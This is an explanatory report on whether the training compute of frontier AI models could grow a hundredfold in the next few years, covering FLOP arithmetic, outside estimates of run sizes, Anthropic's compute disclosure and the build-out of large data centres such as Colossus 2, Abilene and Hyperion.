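# Could AI training runs grow a hundredfold in the next few years?

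## What a hundredfold scale-up would mean

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce one artificial intelligence (AI) model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Developers have paid for this growth because larger training runs have fairly reliably produced more capable models.

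Some people in the industry expect a large increase soon. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works on AI at Microsoft, predicted in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) that "effective compute" would rise a thousandfold by the end of 2028. In an earlier feasibility study, Epoch AI concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

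The opposing view starts from the current construction of data centres, power supply and chip factories for AI. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown a little over threefold a year. Sites with more than a million chips typically take several years to build, according to an Epoch AI analysis of lead times. A developer who trains a new flagship model every year or so, on the biggest machine available, would then scale up three or four times with each generation. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the same trends, forecasts that growth will become three to four times slower still after 2027–2029.

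Part of this disagreement is real and part of it comes from people counting different things, so the units come first.

### Training runs and their units

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. It typically uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

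Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. Developers track its progress through the pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), which measures the model's error in predicting text it has not seen. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things. He points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Training compute covers both stages, so a developer could increase compute a great deal through longer reinforcement learning without changing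 the pretraining loss.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A hundredfold rise adds two to the exponent, taking a total of 10^26 FLOP to 10^28. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, manages about 10^15. Suleyman pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Eight billion people pressing the key once a second would need about a day and a half to match one second of one H100.

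Analysts use H100-equivalents to add up chips of different makes and ages. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100. Whole data centres are usually measured by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes.

### The arithmetic of one run

Four numbers give the training compute of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

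Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves. It is often about 40%, largely because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Training on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP (100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip × 0.4 × about 7.8 million seconds).

Real runs fit the formula well. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, and Epoch AI puts the total at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At full speed those chips would have performed about 10^26 operations, so utilisation was about 40%. The worked example is also close to real runs. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the developers of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each used around 100,000 H100s in 2024, possibly for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run on Epoch AI's published list of findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

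A training run a hundred times the size of the worked example would use 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Suppose first that only the number of chips increases, to ten million H100s. Epoch AI estimates peak power demand at 1,700 watts per H100, including cooling, networking and other overheads, so the total would rise from 170 megawatts to 17 gigawatts. The run would need almost seven data centres the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known, which has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

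Faster chips help, but slowly. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the H100 989 trillion and the B200 of 2024 2,250 trillion, a sevenfold gain in four years. Lower-precision arithmetic adds to this, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. That doubling warrants some caution, though, because 8-bit operations are less precise and it is not always clear which kind published totals count.

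Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% would give at most a 2.5-fold gain, and nobody gets close to 100%. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilisation grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

The remaining way to scale up is to train for longer, but a hundredfold increase would turn a 90-day run into one lasting almost 25 years. Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to exceed one year, because algorithms keep improving and a developer cannot adopt better ones partway through a very long run. On the same hardware, a one-year run would use about four times as much compute as a 90-day run.

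So a real hundredfold increase would have to come from multiplying moderate gains. One way is to replace H100s with B200s (2.3 times), use 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic (2 times) and train for 180 days instead of 90 (2 times). Together these give a factor of about 9 at unchanged utilisation. The remaining factor of 11 must come from using more chips, which means 1.1 million B200s, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Colossus 2 holds, but less than the 3.7 million that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028.

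A hundredfold increase looks surprisingly close because the worked example starts from a 2024 cluster, and Colossus 2 already has 15 times that cluster's capacity. A run that fills Colossus 2 for six months, with new chips and 8-bit arithmetic, has already used up most of the easy gains. A run a hundred times larger than that, at the same length, would take 150 million H100-equivalents. Any estimate of how soon a hundredfold increase could come therefore depends heavily on how large today's runs are. If they are small relative to the capacity of existing machines, a developer could make a big jump by giving one run a larger share of that capacity, without waiting for new buildings.

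### A hundred times what?

"A hundred times" can refer to at least four quantities, which grow at different speeds. The formula gives the compute of the largest single run, and an unqualified "hundredfold scale-up" means a hundredfold rise in that compute.

Effective compute is a broader measure that combines compute with the quality of AI algorithms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used the term this way in a report on the speed of AI progress. If a new method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles without any additional chips. A tenfold rise in training compute, combined with algorithms ten times better, would therefore raise effective compute a hundredfold.

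Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold rise in effective compute by the end of 2028 implies very different growth in training compute depending on whether it includes algorithmic gains. His essay, published in April 2026, about 2.7 years before that date, cites research showing that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, which amounts to a factor of about 17 over the period. If the forecast includes this gain, training compute has to grow only about 60-fold, slightly less than the trend of fivefold a year would deliver. But elsewhere in the essay Suleyman uses "effective compute" for the calculations a computer actually performs during a training job, with no mention of algorithms. On that definition, training compute would have to grow more than twelvefold a year, well over double the trend. The first reading seems much more likely to be what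 he means, and under it even the boldest forecast in the debate is consistent with less than a hundredfold rise in training compute by the end of 2028.

Total computing capacity is a separate measure, and Anthropic's has probably already grown about a hundredfold since 2023. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, that is about a ninetyfold increase in three years. Capacity has probably grown faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computing power than it did in 2023.

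Plans for the next year or two are proportionally more modest. OpenAI forecasts that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, Epoch AI calculates, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year. Elon Musk has announced a target of 10 GW for xAI by 2027, seven times its capacity at the time of the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. Even if Musk meets this ambitious target, a sevenfold rise in the company's total capacity is far less than a hundredfold rise in a single training run.

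It is also hard to tell from a company's total compute how much goes to training the models it releases, because developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Total capacity limits the size of the largest run, but the two can grow at different rates for years.

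Model size grows much more slowly than compute. The FLOP needed for pretraining are roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute increase both at about the same rate, so the number of parameters grows roughly as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute gives about ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Scaled up this way, Llama 3.1 405B would grow from 405 billion parameters to about 4 trillion. A model with a hundred times the parameters would need roughly 10,000 times the compute.

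Many current models, however, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each piece of text. The square-root rule applies most directly to the active parameters. A developer can add inactive ones without adding much training compute, so a model's total parameter count is poor evidence of how much compute went into it.

### Growth rates and horizons

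At a steady growth rate of *g* times a year, a hundredfold rise takes log(100) / log(*g*) years. The table applies this formula to several rates, counting from December 2026. The last two columns give a quantity that has recently grown at about each rate and the source for it.

| Growth per year | Years to 100× | Date reached | Quantity growing at about this rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.9 | Autumn 2029 | Training compute of leading language models | Epoch AI |
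| 4× | 3.3 | Spring 2030 | Anthropic's spending on compute | You |
| 3.3× | 3.9 | Autumn 2030 | Capacity of the largest single data centre | Epoch AI |
| 3× | 4.2 | Early 2031 | OpenAI's spending on compute | You |
| 2.6× | 4.8 | Autumn 2031 | Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter (2.5×) | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for the growth rate in the top row. In an earlier review, it recommended four to five times a year as the baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

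The gap between the top row and the bottom one is more important. If the largest run grows fivefold each year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, then the run must either last longer each year or take up a growing share of the world's chips. With run length, precision and utilisation fixed, that share would double every year. It can keep doubling for a while if it starts small, but not indefinitely, and once the doubling stops, growth would tend to settle at the rates in the lower rows.

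Whether a hundredfold scale-up is plausible depends heavily on the deadline, and three deadlines cover most versions of the claim.

The shortest timeline is within months, by about the middle of 2027. A 90-day run that finishes by then has to start by the end of March, on chips that are already in place or very nearly so, because construction that begins now would not finish in time.

Some new sites will have opened by the end of 2027, a little under thirteen months away. A hundredfold rise by then would still mean growing more than 70-fold a year, compared with a historical trend of fivefold a year.

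The third deadline is about 2030. A run that finishes by the start of that year requires growth of about 4.5 times a year from now, and one that finishes by the end of the year requires about 3.1 times. Both rates are within the table's range, so meeting this deadline depends on how long the recent growth can last.

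## How much compute the largest training runs use today

The largest training run on public record was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders estimated this from partial information, so the true figure could be a few times larger or smaller. Estimates for nearly every recent flagship model are similarly uncertain, because developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Anthropic disclosed its figures in December 2026, and they were lower than many outsiders had assumed.

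### How outsiders estimate training compute

The most direct method is to put estimates of a run's chips, utilisation and training time into the formula for training compute. Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. It did not give the utilisation or the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second. Multiplying the chip time, peak speed and utilisation gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

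The assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision can both be wrong. Large runs typically reach a utilisation of 30–50%, so a wrong guess within that range can throw the estimate off by a factor of up to 1.7. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 adds a twofold error. The chip count is often the least certain figure, because a company may announce a cluster of 100,000 chips and then use only some of them for a given model. An estimate that assumes the whole cluster ran for the whole period is therefore an upper limit.

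A second method is to count the operations directly. Pretraining takes about six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is very close to the total calculated from Meta's chips and training time. The method works well when a developer publishes both numbers, but the leading companies now rarely do. For a mixture-of-experts model, using the total parameters instead of only those active for each token gives a figure several times too high. The rule also covers only pretraining, so it underestimates the total for a model with a long reinforcement learning stage.

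When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI has inferred compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, and takes the median of the estimates. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

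Benchmark estimates also become more biased over time. As algorithms improve, newer models reach a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. Epoch AI declined to use the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. It also excluded models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their reasoning after the user asks a question and may not follow the same curve. Estimates for a more conventional model can also vary widely by method. Epoch AI used benchmarks to estimate 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while *Slowdown After 2028* estimated about 3 × 10^26 by assuming a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

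A training run's compute can also be estimated from its cost. Epoch AI converts between the two by dividing the run's FLOP by a chip's effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying those by an hourly price. At 40% utilisation and an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Epoch AI could use the remark about cost only to place the model somewhere between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

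Some analysts estimate training compute from what a company charges its customers. They use the price and a guess at the profit margin to estimate what the model costs to run, then use the running cost to estimate the number of active parameters, and finally estimate how much compute the developer would have needed to train a model of that size well. Every step adds an assumption, and errors grow along the way. Under the square-root rule, a 40% overestimate of model size doubles the compute estimate.

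Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence label. It considers a "Confident" figure accurate to within a factor of three in either direction, a "Likely" one to within a factor of ten, and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of thirty. If compute grows fivefold a year, even a "Confident" figure could be off by about eight months of growth.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. The compute used in the largest training run therefore grew 22-fold in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds about the same rate since 2020, with compute doubling every 5.2 months.

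The record for publicly known training compute has barely risen since then. Grok 4, released five months after Grok 3, used only about a tenth more compute. More than a year later, in the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would now be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Somebody may have trained a model that large without outsiders being able to tell, because the list of largest known runs depends partly on which companies disclose information. Epoch AI could estimate the compute for the Grok models fairly precisely because xAI and Elon Musk talk openly about their hardware. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Google has plenty of chips, so a larger run there could easily be missing from the list, and so could any model that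 a company keeps to itself.

The other possibility is that the largest runs really have grown more slowly since early 2025. Until December, there was little direct evidence of this from the leading developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes both statements. Kaplan explained that better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress.

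The 10^26 FLOP figure is the threshold for a frontier model in two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Since June, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to another Chinese outlet, IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish made the disclosure partly to show that the current threshold misses capable models, which explains why the company gave a round upper limit and no totals for individual models. Models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and 9 × 10^25 FLOP would both be under that limit.

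The low figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, that McCandlish confirmed the totals include the later stages of training. Without that confirmation, the limit could have applied to pretraining alone and left out a much larger reinforcement learning run.

The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could be above the limit even if most are not, since Anthropic also released a good number of smaller ones during the year. The statement covers only released models, so it excludes three internal ones dated August, September and November 2026. It is also unclear how the company counts compute for a model built from an earlier one or trained on text written by a larger one. Including the compute used for the earlier or larger model could raise the total considerably.

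Anthropic's statement also does not specify whether the operations are 16-bit or 8-bit, which affects how many chips a run needs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 32,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 16,000 in 8-bit.

There is also little reason to apply the figure to other companies. IT之家 reports that McCandlish had no access to competitors' training data but believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If so, OpenAI and Google may have used considerably more compute for models of similar ability.

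### Nesov's revised estimates

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, replied in the same thread the next day. He thinks the later versions of Claude Opus 4, up to 4.8, probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5 possibly did too. He thinks Mythos and Fable could well have taken more, and that Opus 5.5 probably did.

Nesov's revision for Opus 4 shows how much an outside estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check. He had assumed 50,000 H100s' worth of compute in 8-bit arithmetic for three months, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had chosen 8-bit because Nvidia appeared to be prioritizing it. Its newer Rubin chips run 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on older chips. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, such a run would suit a model with 650 billion active parameters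 trained on 120 tokens per parameter.

That is three times Anthropic's limit, so Nesov revised the estimate. In a reply to backslashN, he now suggests 25,000 H100s' worth of compute in 16-bit arithmetic, about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. Both ways of calculating the total then give roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a quarter of the earlier figure because the revision halves the amount of hardware and switches to 16-bit, in which the same chips perform half as many operations.

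The smaller model has fewer active parameters and is therefore cheaper to run, so at the same price Anthropic's profit margin should be higher than Nesov believes it is. To get back to a realistic margin, he lowered his assumption for chip efficiency when serving customers from 60–70% of the maximum to perhaps 40%. This is a reasonable fix, but it means the old numbers fit the price data quite well even though they were wrong about the training compute by a factor of four.

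The same kind of correction applies to the largest models. Nesov earlier estimated that the biggest runs behind 2026 models used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit, equivalent to 200,000 H100s running for three months. For Claude Fable 5, he now assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit. If that is right, Anthropic's largest released models began from a run somewhat smaller than Grok 4's. He also guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same model with additional training, which would make its total higher. These are guesses by a well-informed outsider. Anthropic has confirmed only the limit of 10^26 for most of its models.

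### A hundred times which run?

The table applies a hundredfold increase to three starting points. The last two columns give the number of chips needed at 40% utilisation, first for a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic and then for a 180-day run in 8-bit.

| Starting point (FLOP) | What it represents | 100 times as much | H100-equivalents, 90 days, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 180 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
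| 10^26 | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^28 | 3.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^28 | 16 million | 4 million |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov's earlier figure for the largest 2026 models | 1.3 × 10^29 | 42 million | 10 million |

The computing capacity needed varies greatly between the rows. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could in principle perform 10^28 FLOP in a little over three months of 8-bit training. The run in the second row would need slightly more than the capacity that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028, and the run in the third row would need almost three times that capacity.

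The middle row is currently the best starting point for the world's largest run, since Grok 4's training compute is already about five times Anthropic's limit. A Claude model trained with 10^28 FLOP would use a hundred times as much compute as most of this year's Claude models, but only 20 times as much as Grok 4. Journalists covering such a model could easily confuse the two comparisons.

Anthropic's disclosure lowers the target for a hundredfold increase, but whether that target will be reached sooner depends on how future runs are forecast. Suppose an analyst finds that today's runs are a quarter of the size they had assumed, but has a separate, reliable count of the chips that will be available later. The target then falls by a factor of four while the expected capacity stays the same, so at fivefold growth a year the target would be reached about ten months earlier.

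But many forecasts of future runs rest on the same assumptions as the estimates of current ones. An analyst who wrongly assumed 8-bit arithmetic for this year's model probably assumed it for next year's as well. Nesov, for example, also cut his estimate for Anthropic's next, larger run by a factor of four, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Because both estimates fell, the increase from the largest 2026 model to the next one changed only from about 4.6-fold to fivefold. A hundredfold increase is about as far away as it was before the correction.

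### What happens to the fivefold trend

The disclosure does not overturn Epoch AI's historical trend. The estimates for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and the Grok models do not depend on information about Anthropic, and they support rapid growth up to early 2025. The most recent part of the trend is less certain because its estimates rely most on indirect evidence, and because improving algorithms push estimates based on benchmarks upwards.

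If the newest runs are a quarter of their estimated size, then by a rough calculation training compute has grown 2,500-fold since 2020 instead of 10,000-fold, and annual growth falls to about 3.9-fold. At that rate, a hundredfold rise would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9. The smaller starting point would make the hundredfold target smaller too, but compute would also grow toward it more slowly.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown even more slowly since GPT-4. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, growth has been only about 2.3-fold a year. If some company has reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP without announcing it, the rate is about threefold a year. Fivefold annual growth since GPT-4 would require a run of almost 10^28 FLOP by now, and there is no public sign of one.

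Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated growth of 4.6 times a year and projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario, in which companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment, had about 10, and its aggressive scenario had about 80. The count covers all developers and treats different versions of one base model as a single entry, so Anthropic's statement is not enough to determine the total. But Anthropic is one of the few companies that could afford many such runs, and most of its 2026 models are below that threshold, so the lower half of the range now looks more likely.

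Lack of money or chips cannot be the reason in Anthropic's case. By the cost formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour costs less than 2% of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion according to You. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, while most of its training runs have stayed below a fixed limit. Compute spending is therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest run, at least over a year or two.

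Given this gap, Anthropic evidently has room to train a much larger model whenever it considers that worthwhile. Nesov guesses that the next one will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would be a large step up. However, 机器之心 reports that Kaplan believes a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on its pace of research. If other companies come to agree, competition will give them less reason to keep multiplying the size of their largest run by five each year.

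## How fast data centres and their power supply can be built

A much larger training run needs a data centre that can house and power its chips, and building one usually takes far longer than the run itself. A new AI data centre typically takes 16 to 20 months from land clearing to the first working computers, and another year or more to reach full size. SpaceXAI has been about twice as fast in Memphis, where it started from existing buildings and brought in its own gas turbines. Even so, no known site is likely to be large enough for a training run with a hundred times Grok 4's compute by the end of 2027.

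### From empty land to a training run

The first step is to find land and a utility that can supply very large amounts of electricity. Meta approached the Louisiana utility Entergy about what became its Hyperion site in January 2024, and site work began that December, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. Amazon chose its site at New Carlisle, Indiana, in late 2022, according to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon’s Indiana AI Megaproject*. Crews started clearing the land more than a year later. Construction times often leave out this stage. Epoch AI, for example, starts counting at the first visible clearing or construction.

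The construction of Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, is unusually well documented. Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* timeline. Oracle began delivering racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational in late September. Construction therefore took roughly 13 months, and installing the chips took roughly three more.

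Much of the construction work goes into cooling and power. A rack in an ordinary data centre uses about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, uses more than 100. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outside the building.

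Electricity from the grid arrives through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, enough for the first two buildings. The developers added a 1-gigawatt substation for the larger campus, but it did not look complete until July 2026.

Epoch AI normally assumes that a building's chips can start running 150 days after the roof is on, which allows time to finish the interior and install the racks and network. It assumes a later date if satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then. A 90-day training run that began the day Abilene's first building opened would have finished about 19 months after the land clearing, and could have used only 127,000 H100-equivalents.

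A faster estimate, based on Abilene and SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis, is about nine months for construction and two or three for installing chips. The installation time matches Abilene well, but nine months looks too short to construct a new building, since Abilene took 13. The first seven buildings at New Carlisle took more than 16 months in all, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* timeline.

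The Colossus sites comfortably beat the estimate, but both used existing buildings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* timeline begins in April 2024 with the conversion of a former Electrolux building, which held 100,000 working H100s by early September. The first cluster at Colossus 2 came online less than eight months after land clearing, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* timeline.

Very little construction that starts now can therefore affect training runs by the middle of 2027. If a company began building a copy of Colossus 1 today and matched its construction speed, the site would open in mid-April with about 7% of Colossus 2's present capacity. A 90-day training run there would end in July.

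### The largest sites in late 2026

The table gives Epoch AI's current estimates for the three largest sites by power, together with Hyperion and one Chinese site. IT power is what the chips and other computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

| Site | Land clearing | First capacity | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW and 1.8 million in Feb 2027 |
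| New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW and 1.7 million in March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Complete |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Dec 2024 | End of 2028 | 0 | 0 | 2,064 MW and 5.2 million at the end of 2029 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Oct 2023 | June 2025 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW and 141,000 in Feb 2028 |

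Most of these figures come from satellite images of cooling equipment, along with permits and company statements. The true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Colossus 2 grew fastest, from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026, and it has added another 300 MW since. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site, so SpaceXAI cannot use all of that capacity for its own training.

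New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because it runs on Amazon's less energy-efficient Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI expects 14 more buildings to open there in March 2028, but it extrapolated that date from the time the first 16 buildings took.

Abilene's last two buildings probably opened around the start of November, about four months later than an earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but later decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* review, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project. OpenAI's next large Texas site, Shackelford, is 20 kilometres away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* page projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents there, none of which were online as of July. The site is due to be completed in late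 2028.

Hyperion's schedule has slipped badly. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In the latest update to its *Meta Hyperion* timeline, from late November, Epoch AI expects 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and the full 5.2 million a year later. Three of the nine main buildings already looked complete in September 2026, with their cooling nearly installed. They still need electricity from the gas-fired plants next to the campus, which Entergy does not expect to run until the end of 2028.

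Meta plans 5 GW of IT capacity at the site, well beyond those nine buildings' present power supply, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The Next Web reports that the campus will need ten gas-fired plants with a combined output of more than 7 GW. At 5 GW, the site would be about four times as large as Colossus 2, but Epoch AI gives no date for reaching that capacity.

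Horinger is much smaller. An early-November report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview puts its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, based on Colossus 2's size in June. The newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to about 5.5%. Horinger draws almost 14% as much power, so each megawatt there supports only about 40% as much computing. Better access to electricity would do little to close that gap while Huawei's chips remain this far behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about half of what Colossus 1 has today. But Horinger is one of several large Chinese sites, and Alibaba's at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January.

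### Converting compute into gigawatts

One gigawatt of Blackwell chips can perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. The calculation has four steps:

1. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 140–180 kilowatts, plus roughly 10% for networking. One gigawatt therefore runs between 365,000 and 465,000 chips. A round figure is 400,000.
2. In the GB200 version, each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Together, 400,000 of them reach 2 × 10^21.
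3. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 8 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
4. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, which gives 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Abilene is a useful check because it has almost exactly this much computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates its peak speed at 2.02 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, so the whole site would perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. It uses 824 MW of IT power, or around 1.2 GW including cooling. That is 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP per gigawatt of IT power and a little over 5 × 10^27 per gigawatt of total power. The rounded figure of 6 × 10^27 falls between the two.

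The next table applies it to hundredfold targets of 10^28 FLOP for most 2026 Claude models, 5 × 10^28 for Grok 4, and 10^29 (rounded down from 1.3 × 10^29) for Nesov's earlier estimate of this year's largest runs. The last column uses the computing capacity per gigawatt that Epoch AI expects at Hyperion, which is about two and a half times the Blackwell figure because the chips are newer.

| Training compute | Blackwell, 90 days | Blackwell, 180 days | Hyperion's planned chips, 90 days |
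|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.7 GW | 0.8 GW | 0.6 GW |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 8.3 GW | 4.2 GW | 3.2 GW |
| 10^29 FLOP | 17 GW | 8.3 GW | 6.4 GW |

All of this assumes 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit, the Blackwell figures double.

Colossus 2 could already complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days if SpaceXAI and its customers gave up the whole machine for it. With the expansion planned for February, a run from April to June 2027 could reach 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. That is the most any single known site could deliver in a 90-day run by the middle of the year, but only about 22 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

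The target of 5 × 10^28 FLOP is much harder. A 90-day run on Blackwell chips would need more than half of the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. A longer run would need less power, but would still fall short at the end of 2027. If SpaceXAI used the expanded Colossus 2, its largest site, for nothing else during the ten months from the end of February to the end of December, the run would reach about 3.8 × 10^28 FLOP, three-quarters of the target. The shortfall is within the error of the capacity estimates, but SpaceXAI's customers would have to leave the site.

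Larger sites should make the target feasible in 2028. In its June data, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa to have 3.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2027. A run using the whole site from then would take seven months and finish around June 2028.

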